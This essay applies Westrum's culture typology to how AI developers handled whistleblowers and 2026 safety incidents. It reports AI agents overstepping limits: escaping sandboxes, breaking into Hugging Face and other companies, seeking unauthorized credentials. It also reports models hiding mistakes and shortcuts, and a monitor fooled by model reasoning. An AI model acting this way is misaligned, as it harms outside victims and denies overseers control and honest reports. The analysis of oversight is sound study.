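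European law protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when an authority has failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. It is also less helpful to people employed in California, where several of the main developers have their headquarters.

Coxon's letter led three senators to jointly back a broader AI safety bill in September 2026. The next month, House Democrats wrote to OpenAI asking Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They probably would not have asked for a promise if a federal AI law already forbade such firings. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argues that the firings show the danger of leaving such matters to the companies. Koch founded AIWI, which helps AI whistleblowers, so he mostly sees the cases that go wrong.

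### Warnings that changed a decision

OpenAI's withdrawal of its exit terms is the clearest public example of employees' objections leading to a change, but the company acted only after the press had published the terms. With less publicity, OpenAI also revised its whistleblowing policy after AIWI and a group of experts assessed the 2024 version and sent their findings to its leadership. The new version closed some of the gaps. In this case the messengers were outsiders, and the decision concerned a policy document rather than a model.

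Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to House Democrats, who cite The New York Times. Like the 1985 briefing on Challenger's O-rings, the warning reached people with the power to act. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress in August. It has since said that its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the events. This is a generous test, because engineers who know what happened can tune a monitor to catch it, but it suggests that better monitoring might have helped.

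The letter from the fired researchers contains some evidence in OpenAI's favour. They write that until their dismissal, staff could raise safety concerns, disagree openly and consult independent experts. The researchers have little reason to flatter OpenAI after being fired, although the praise also makes the change they allege look sharper.

Employees who leave are not a representative sample of those who raise concerns. Suppose 200 employees of a company raise a safety concern in one year and managers act on 150 of the concerns. Of the 50 employees whose concerns managers don't act on, five resign, and two of those five go public. Outsiders hear two stories of failure, although the company acted on three-quarters of the concerns. They could hear the same two stories about a company whose managers acted on none, if fear of losing shares kept everyone else from going public.

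Statistics on whistleblowers similarly undercount the concerns that managers resolve. Three-quarters of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards had first raised the problem inside their organization, according to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*. This suggests that people usually try internal channels first, but it cannot show how often those channels work, because someone whose manager fixed the problem had no reason to contact the SEC. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports received under SB 53, which will also leave out warnings that managers acted on before anyone contacted the state.

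## How AI developers have responded to incidents and failed tests

In 2026 several AI developers learned that models they were testing had broken into other organizations' computers. The warning signs often came from alarms and log files instead of worried employees, but someone still had to notice them, pass them on and act. Westrum's scale of six responses to an anomaly, from suppression to inquiry, therefore applies to these cases.

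Westrum's scale is harder to use when a company publishes its own account of what went wrong. A developer may publish a long, frank report because it wants to learn or because it wants to appear to. Westrum uses "public relations" to mean playing a problem down, but an AI developer can also gain from playing one up, because a model that can break into another company is evidently powerful. A report is easier to stage than an outside investigation with good access, a fix made everywhere the fault might exist, or a loss of time, money or a product because of a finding.

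### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI tested how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. It ran many copies of them as agents, which work through a task on their own, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them used a message board that agents had improvised inside an OpenAI system, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

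The attack followed about six weeks of warning signs. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report and its shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did | Closest step on Westrum's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and saw forbidden internet access | Nothing that alerted the leaders of the response in July | Unclear |
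| 27 June | An alarm led responders to a test whose agents were using a message board | Let the test continue | Public relations |
| 5 July | An outage led responders to a serious breach of an internal system | Rebuilt the system, blocked the known route and resumed tests on 7 July | Local fix |
| 19 July | Another alarm led them to the agents' wider activity | Stopped the tests, found the link to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed it on 21 July | Start of a global fix |

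The entry for 27 June reflects that the responders accepted that something had happened and judged it unimportant, though it may look odd because the public knew nothing about what happened. Their judgement is easier to criticize in hindsight, because a test of hacking sets off alarms about hacking and many of them are presumably harmless.

The rebuild in early July happened to wipe the message board. Agents had built a new one by 8 July, a day after the tests resumed. OpenAI had closed the route it knew about but had not dealt with the reasons agents kept looking for routes, such as the impossible tasks.

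OpenAI says responders found the message board on 27 June, but it was not apparent to the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July. Another team had seen it in use about 40 days before the outage. The case resembles one of Stasser's hidden profiles, because one team knew that agents were communicating, another knew that they had taken over a system, and the two facts were much more alarming together. OpenAI says such behaviour does not always fit its categories for safety and security incidents. It also says it had monitored its models' written reasoning mainly when staff used them for coding, and less in research. That is consistent with the warning two employees had reportedly given executives months earlier.

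#### Disclosure under pressure

OpenAI went public one day after it connected its agents to the break-in. Hugging Face had already detected the attack and announced it on 16 July, and by the time the two companies compared notes on 20 July, its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI system in their evidence. OpenAI probably could not have kept its part secret for long, so its quick disclosure is weak evidence that it would have disclosed an incident nobody else knew about.

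The details came more slowly. By 29 July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original statement (Fortune, 2026). Helen Toner, who runs a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, had called on OpenAI to share far more (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI published its 37-page technical report on 26 August, five weeks after the first disclosure.

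In the report, OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and it calls the incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, used the same phrase in a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence, so OpenAI was not playing the danger down.

#### What the outside investigators could examine

METR published its own report the same day. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They received more than a thousand full records of what agents had done and written, and had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of them. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

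OpenAI set the dates and the seven questions in scope, and it could remove any information that was not already public. METR said that, apart from cuts described in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also admitted that, while drafting the report, it had considered whether publishing it might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

OpenAI stresses in its technical report that the agents were looking for solutions online, but METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected a check on how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

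METR's work supports reading OpenAI's disclosure as an inquiry into the models. It gives much less support for reading it as an inquiry into the company, because METR did not examine OpenAI's investigation process, its planned fixes or the earlier incidents in training. The public has only OpenAI's account of why the warnings of May and June went no further, which is the most important question under Westrum's typology. OpenAI said it was still reviewing its procedures. An outside report on who knew what, and when, would settle whether that review amounts to inquiry.

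### OpenAI's pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI's changes went well beyond the test that had gone wrong. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the attack. It also extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing, and tightened network controls across its research systems. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. This rule requires whoever wants to continue to show that the alert is false, whereas engineers at Thiokol had to prove that a launch was unsafe. The rule might have stopped the test on 27 June.

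On 18 August OpenAI announced a slowdown. It had paused the largest planned training run of its kind, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), and Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was moving resources to safety. A pause loses a developer time against its rivals, so it is better evidence of inquiry than a promise. But the break-in was only one reason for the slowdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's highest level of danger in cybersecurity. Announcing this warns the public, but it also advertises the model.

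In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that hid mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use and uploaded files to public websites. No outside victim was about to expose any of these incidents, which makes the disclosure more convincing than the one in July. OpenAI also promised to report straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving other organizations will take longer, and these may well be the most serious. Any employee can flag a case and, if overruled on disclosure, take it to senior leaders.

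Four days later, on 20 September, a research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in a filter. The system for shutting it down also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. The escape shows that OpenAI's August repairs were incomplete, so it had not yet fully achieved the global fix it intended.

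OpenAI then set its strongest models to attack its rebuilt barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the models found new ways out of isolated systems and new paths to the internet. This is what Westrum calls requisite imagination, because OpenAI looked for problems before an alarm reported them. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports the more drastic step of taking frontier model training offline. By November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had a central system that could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release.

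These changes affect far more than one test, but OpenAI wrote the rules and decides whether it has met them. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to document safety before continuing any frontier training run of the kind OpenAI had paused. Three days later, the press reported the disputed dismissal of Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead that work.

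#### GPT-6.1 Astra

That autumn, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model failed internal safety tests. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards for alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

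Here the bad news evidently reached people with the power to act, and they acted before the public could be harmed. A sceptic might answer that shelving a model is good publicity for a company under criticism, and that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only about seven weeks later. Withdrawing one model is also a local fix. OpenAI could answer the sceptic by publishing both models' results on the same tests, along with what it changed in training. The response would count as inquiry if GPT-6.2 passed because OpenAI had found and removed the cause of the deception, but not if it passed because the standard had changed.

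### The intrusions by Claude models

Nobody at Anthropic noticed when Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. McKerchar points out in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that Anthropic began looking after OpenAI's disclosure. It searched 141,006 past test runs and reported three intrusions on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup had left them connected.

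In August, while collecting records for METR, an outside investigator, Anthropic's staff found a fourth intrusion in runs that the company's own search had missed. It dated from January and became public about eight months after it happened. Anthropic then made a global fix, on Westrum's scale, by scanning about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It found no other case as serious.

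An outside company, Irregular, had built all the tests involved. At first Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures and said the models seemed to have believed the targets were part of the exercise. That explanation is convenient for a company that sells models, because it blames how the tests were set up. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether the disclosure was marketing, and one of the firm's analysts joked that Anthropic was boasting of three break-ins when OpenAI had only one.

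In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had been reckless and had misread evidence in ways that let them continue. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of programs, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic's researchers later replayed parts of this run with clearer signs that the target was real. The model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

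Several of the other findings were also unflattering:

- Testing before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.
- In a simulated version of the worst case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30 per cent of the time.
- One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems would have missed the original incident, because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that nothing was real.

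Anthropic replaced its first explanation with one that made it look worse, which a company interested only in its image would have had little reason to do. The report also has passages that serve Anthropic's image, stressing that each Claude model acted alone and hid nothing, which encourages readers to compare them favourably with OpenAI's agents.

Anthropic says it has added tests for these behaviours, strengthened its monitoring and set conditions for partners that test unreleased models without safeguards. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions on real systems. Correcting only the faulty set-up would have been too narrow a response, because it could not have prevented this case.

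METR agreed to investigate the four intrusions on terms that look better than those at OpenAI. According to Anthropic, METR has eight weeks, with an option to extend, and can see records from outside the dates of the incidents. Anthropic also says its employees may share confidential information with METR. The value of these terms depends on whether METR can publish conclusions that Anthropic dislikes, including any about how staff overlooked an intrusion for months.

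### Meta and Google

CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Both developers confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems. They therefore didn't deny the incidents, but they could still have treated them as unimportant. To place Meta and Google higher on Westrum's scale, an outsider would need to know who noticed the intrusions, how long the developers waited before acting, and whether they searched their other tests as Anthropic did.

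Google has been more forthcoming about a mistake in training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run that penalised the model for taking shortcuts, such as gaming a task instead of doing it properly. By accident, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

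Penalising the model for discussing its shortcuts is much like punishing a messenger. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts it openly discussed would have thought it was improving, just as a hospital manager might be pleased to receive fewer error reports from frightened nurses. Google's staff also looked at the shortcuts the model didn't mention, and found that the penalty had made its reasoning a worse guide to its behaviour.

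Google had no victim to notify and could probably have kept the mistake to itself. Publishing it helps other developers avoid the same error, which supports reading the disclosure as inquiry. But Google also uses the story to support its existing policy of not penalizing what models write in their reasoning, and the story appears in a document about how responsibly Google develops its models. Evidence that Google had checked its other training runs for the same accident, and retrained any affected models, would show that it had taken on extra work because of the finding.

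### Lawsuits and subpoenas

Developers now face legal pressure to reveal more. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began an inquiry in the summer and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

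With a subpoena, the FTC or a court could ask about a particular week without the company's permission. It could therefore examine what METR could not, such as why OpenAI's responders let the test continue on 27 June. The public might not learn the answer, since companies often settle such cases before trial.

Legal pressure can also make companies less frank. California has to show that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, and OpenAI's report contains a dated list of warnings. Publishing that list may hurt OpenAI in court, which counts in favour of reading the report as inquiry. But the next developer's lawyers may advise leaving such a list out. If frank companies are easier to sue than silent ones, the law will punish those who report problems, as Westrum's pathological organizations do.

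OpenAI and Anthropic published their most detailed reports before California sued and before the FTC confirmed its subpoenas. The lawsuit therefore cannot have prompted the reports, but the companies may already have known about the FTC's inquiry, and they were under pressure from the press and other AI companies.

### Whether one developer's lessons reached the others

General warnings were available before July. METR had recently documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic had reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat, according to The Decoder. Anyone who read these reports could have asked whether their own tests were sealed off.

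Developers had no more specific warnings because nobody had found the incidents yet. Claude broke into outside systems in January, but Anthropic did not know until August and so could not have warned OpenAI. OpenAI's models uploaded files to public websites in October 2025 and January 2026, and OpenAI did not disclose this until September. If OpenAI had noticed and reported the first case promptly, other developers would have had about nine months' notice before the attack on Hugging Face. The Frontier Model Forum and other bodies for sharing information between developers can only pass on incidents that a member has noticed.

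Anthropic learned from OpenAI's public disclosure within days. As a result, it discovered three old intrusions and probably prevented some new ones, although nobody can count those. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying in July that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety. Anthropic's search supports his view, because Anthropic began it only in response to a rival's public embarrassment.

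Meta and Google are harder to judge, because a confirmation in August or September does not show when an intrusion took place. If their models broke into other companies before 21 July, OpenAI's disclosure came too late to help. If the intrusions came later, Meta and Google had a detailed public warning and their tests were still not secure. OpenAI had the fullest warning, and one of its models escaped again in September.

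In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* drew on the break-in to argue that governments should set safety and security requirements for all developers. Similar incidents at three rivals suggest that the problem was shared, and binding rules would also apply to OpenAI, though the proposal can look self-serving because it turns one company's failure into a problem for the whole industry. Requiring developers to report when an intrusion occurred and when they discovered it would show how long each developer had been unaware.

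## Where AI developers fall on the typology

Nobody appears to have published a classification of AI developers by Westrum's three types. The closest work starts from other theories. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies Vaughan's explanation of the Challenger accident to AI companies, including her idea of structural secrecy, in which the division of labour and the chain of command keep people from hearing about a danger even though nobody is hiding it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) also draws on earlier disasters, but warns that managers cannot simply install a safety culture and expect it to reduce risk by a known amount.

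Anyone can still attempt a placement from public evidence, as long as readers can see each step and redo it.

### What would count as evidence

We decide what would point to each type before looking at any company, then go through Westrum's table row by row. The entries below adapt the table to AI developers.

| Row | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | Leaders hide a danger to protect their own position | Leaders ask only whether staff followed procedure | Leaders give up time or money because of a danger |
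| Cooperation | Safety and product teams keep facts from each other | Safety staff see a model only at a fixed review | Safety staff work on a model from the start and can change the plan |
| Messengers | Managers punish them | Nobody answers them | Managers act on what they report |
| Responsibilities | Nobody answers for a danger | Each team answers for its own part, and some dangers fall between teams | Staff act on dangers outside their own job |
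| Bridging | Managers forbid contact between teams | Contact needs clearance | Managers arrange contact |
| Failure | The company blames one person | The company establishes who broke a rule | The company finds the cause and looks for it elsewhere |
| Novelty | Managers bury new safety ideas | Ideas wait for approval | The company adopts them and keeps them when they become costly |

The next step is to grade the evidence by its source. Official evidence is a finding by a court or regulator. Company evidence is a document or statement from the developer. Named evidence is testimony from someone who gives their name, and unnamed evidence is a press report that relies on anonymous sources. A row with no evidence stays empty. The grades show how easily an outsider can check a claim, so an unnamed engineer may still be right where an official finding is wrong.

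Nearly every AI developer looks bureaucratic when judged only by company documents, because these documents describe duties, reviews and reporting channels.

### OpenAI row by row

OpenAI makes the best worked example because both the company and the press have published so much about it.

**Orientation.** OpenAI accepted delays when it paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But when warned about poor monitoring, executives reportedly said that tests had to move fast. In July 2026 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo seen by WIRED that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence". A preoccupation with speed fits neither the pathological focus on personal power nor the bureaucratic focus on rules. It could even pass for generative under DORA's label for that type, "performance oriented", although Westrum means devotion to a mission.

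**Cooperation.** Chen announced in a memo that OpenAI's safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, in a new post as vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, Chen said safety work needed an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. At least one part of that work came late before the change. OpenAI reported that outside testers of its latest model finished only after many of its own teams were already using it.

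**Responsibilities.** Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of staff from several departments recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board can reverse their decision. The written responsibilities are clear, but the people keep changing. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four departures by mid-August: Heidecke, the former safety leader Sandhini Agarwal, the chief futurist Joshua Achiam, and the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, who had stayed less than a year.

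That month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. A spokesperson denied to The Next Web that the company had disbanded the team (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improving AI all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. OpenAI had not previously named the executive in charge of this work. Having one specialist for each danger fits Westrum's bureaucratic type, because an anomaly may fall outside every specialist's area, as OpenAI found with the Hugging Face attack.

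**Bridging.** OpenAI lets employees read summaries of the Safety Advisory Group's test results and recommendations, within limits of confidentiality. The project tents that unnamed sources described in 2025 are evidence against bridging. In early 2026 the company also disbanded its mission alignment team, created in 2024 to promote the goal of AI that benefits everyone, and moved the seven members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The move could improve bridging if the seven take their shared concern into their new teams, but they could also lose touch with one another and with the concern.

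**Novelty.** The relevant new ideas are about safety. OpenAI built a system in which a strong model reads the full history of the company's internal coding agents, including their reasoning, and alerts staff to suspicious actions. It was slow to spread the idea, extending such monitoring to training and testing only after the Hugging Face attack. In May 2026 it also disclosed that it had accidentally graded some models' written reasoning during training, and said it had fixed the fault. Google described a similar accident five months later. Ideas that managers reject rarely become public, so any company may look better on this row than it deserves.

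The remaining rows of the typology cover how an organization treats messengers and how it responds to failure. The dismissals of three safety researchers, which bear on the messengers row, are still in dispute. OpenAI's best evidence that it responds to failure with inquiry is its dated list of missed warnings.

### How two fair readers could disagree

A charitable and a sceptical reader could accept all of these facts and still fill in the table differently.

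| Row | Main evidence | Charitable reader | Sceptical reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | Pauses and a shelved model (company); reply to the warning (unnamed) | Generative | None of the three |
| Cooperation | Chen's reasons for the reorganization (company) | Generative | Bureaucratic |
| Messengers | Disputed dismissals (named) | Bureaucratic | Pathological |
| Responsibilities | Preparedness Framework (company) | Bureaucratic | Bureaucratic |
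| Bridging | Access to test summaries (company); tents (unnamed) | Bureaucratic | Pathological |
| Failure | Report on the Hugging Face attack (company) | Generative | Bureaucratic |
| Novelty | Monitoring of agents (company) | Generative | Bureaucratic |

A charitable reader would call OpenAI mostly generative, while a sceptic would call it bureaucratic with some pathological traits. The two agree on one row out of seven.

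Cooperation is an example. On a charitable reading, the July reorganization involves safety staff while engineers can still change a model, and gives both groups a superior with authority over them. The newsletter *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* is more critical, pointing out that safety staff report to Glaese, who reports to the chief of research. A warning that would delay a model therefore goes to people whose job is to produce models. Thiokol's Bob Lund was in a similar position when his superior told him to take off his engineering hat. According to The Next Web, the reorganization was also the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader.

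OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, under the new structure, which supports the charitable reading of that structure. But Congress and the press were watching closely by then, so the structure may have had little to do with the decision. OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing, for each model before and after July, how long before release safety staff first examined it and how often their findings changed the plan.

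### What outside ratings measure

The most detailed outside rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. It covers nine companies and uses evidence collected up to 3 June, before OpenAI's incidents and reorganizations that summer. The institute gathered public documents, press reports and answers to a questionnaire, which five of the companies completed, and sorted this evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven independent experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, without fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

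| Developer | Overall grade and score | Governance and accountability | Quality of whistleblowing policy, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C- | 5.6 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | 4.7 |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | 0.5 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | 0.0 |
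| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | 0.5 |

Most of the indicators concern things a company can publish or a tester can measure, such as safety plans, test results and watermarks. They give little evidence of whether bad news from a tester reaches the chief executive. The institute acknowledges that its method may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to measure, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

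One indicator, on reporting culture, comes close to Westrum's row on messengers. Its evidence includes past cases, secrecy agreements, leaks and departures. The institute's standard of good practice is an anonymous survey in which at least 70 per cent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The institute lists no such survey for any of the nine companies. Its experts also found that the companies' written policies often didn't match their records, and that the mismatch was greatest at Meta.

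Other ratings are less closely related to information flow. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports on a tracker that compares how models behave as agents, but a company whose staff speak freely can still build a badly behaved model. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimates that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. A larger safety staff would probably notice more dangers, but Caffey and Rocha had difficulty only after they had noticed the dangers.

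### Six developers compared

The next table applies the procedure to six developers, using P, B and G for pathological, bureaucratic and generative. "None" means that no type fits, and "unclear" means that the evidence does not point to a type. The word after the comma gives the strongest kind of evidence. For every developer except OpenAI, most entries on cooperation, responsibilities and novelty come from the institute's files. A dash means that neither those files nor the incidents and dismissals of recent years provide evidence, though other public evidence may exist.

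| Row | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | G or none, company | G or none, company | – | – | – | – |
| Cooperation | B or G, company | – | B, company | B, company | – | – |
| Messengers | P or B, named | B or G, company | P or B, official | P, official | Unclear, named | P, named |
| Responsibilities | B, company | B, company | B, company | B, company | Unclear, company | Unclear, company |
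| Bridging | P or B, company | G, unnamed | – | – | – | – |
| Failure | B or G, company | B or G, company | B or G, company | Unclear, company | Unclear, company | Unclear, company |
| Novelty | B or G, company | B or G, company | B or G, company | Unclear, company | – | – |

Thirteen of the 42 cells are empty, and seven more are unclear. Only two contain an official finding, and neither concerns AI safety. The US National Labor Relations Board ruled that some of Meta's confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses were illegal. A British tribunal dismissed a claim by a Google sales employee who said the company had retaliated against her for reporting a manager. The entry for Alibaba comes from 2021, when the company dismissed a woman whose internal complaints had led to no action and who had then publicly accused her manager of sexual assault. These cases involve the parent companies, whose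 AI laboratories may be different.

The only unqualified generative rating (G) is Anthropic's for bridging. It is based on press accounts of open debate inside the company, which are the weakest kind of evidence. The leak of Amodei's memo has since given him a reason to write less freely.

Responsibilities is the row where company documents differ most usefully:

- At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves major decisions and the chief executive has the last word. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing.
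- At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides. The framework does not specify what power the board has over a release.
- Google DeepMind has several review councils but names no role that makes the final decision. An engineer there who wanted to stop a launch could not learn from the framework whom to convince.
- xAI assigns owners to particular risks without defining who decides on a release.

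On novelty, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all expanded their safety frameworks. But all three, like OpenAI, have weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Such a promise was a new safety idea, and the companies retreated from it as the models that might trigger it came closer. They could reply that a pause by one company would only hand the lead to a less careful rival. That may be right, but it still means they retreated from the idea once acting on it could put them at a disadvantage.

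xAI's entry for failure shows why some evidence fits no column. Twice in 2025 someone changed the standing instructions for its chatbot Grok without authorization, and the chatbot began to censor political content or make racially charged statements. xAI then published the instructions and promised to keep them up to date. Outsiders can now spot another such change, but publication does not explain how anyone could make one without approval.

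### How disclosure distorts the picture

A company that publishes more about itself gives critics more to criticize. OpenAI was the only developer to tell the Future of Life Institute in useful detail how outside testing related to internal use, and the institute listed the answer as a weakness. The companies that gave less detail may have done the same or worse.

Suppose two developers each have 20 safety incidents a year and mishandle five of them. One publishes 16 incidents, and outsiders learn of about four that it mishandled. The other publishes none, but journalists discover two, which would include an average of 0.5 mishandled incidents. The open company appears to mishandle eight times as many incidents as the other, although their records are identical. Edmondson's counts of hospital errors had the same problem.

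A company can also score poorly because it discloses little. The institute gave no points for the quality of whistleblowing policies where it had no information, so DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero on that measure. On their treatment of whistleblowers, it found no reports of retaliation at either company. Some of its experts noted this absence, and others said there was little to evaluate. xAI did not answer the 2026 questionnaire and fell from fourth place to seventh, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall reflects its practices and how much reflects its lack of disclosure.

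The bias is probably greatest for Chinese developers. China requires AI providers to report some incidents to the authorities, so evidence that an American company might publish on its website may instead be in government records. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the questionnaire. It said it had rehearsed its emergency plan and had a named incident commander, but it skipped the questions on whistleblowing.

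A fairer comparison would use only the rows of Westrum's table for which every company has supplied the same kind of evidence. For OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, that leaves little beyond the row on responsibilities. Their published frameworks show who is supposed to make decisions, but almost nothing about who speaks up or who listens.
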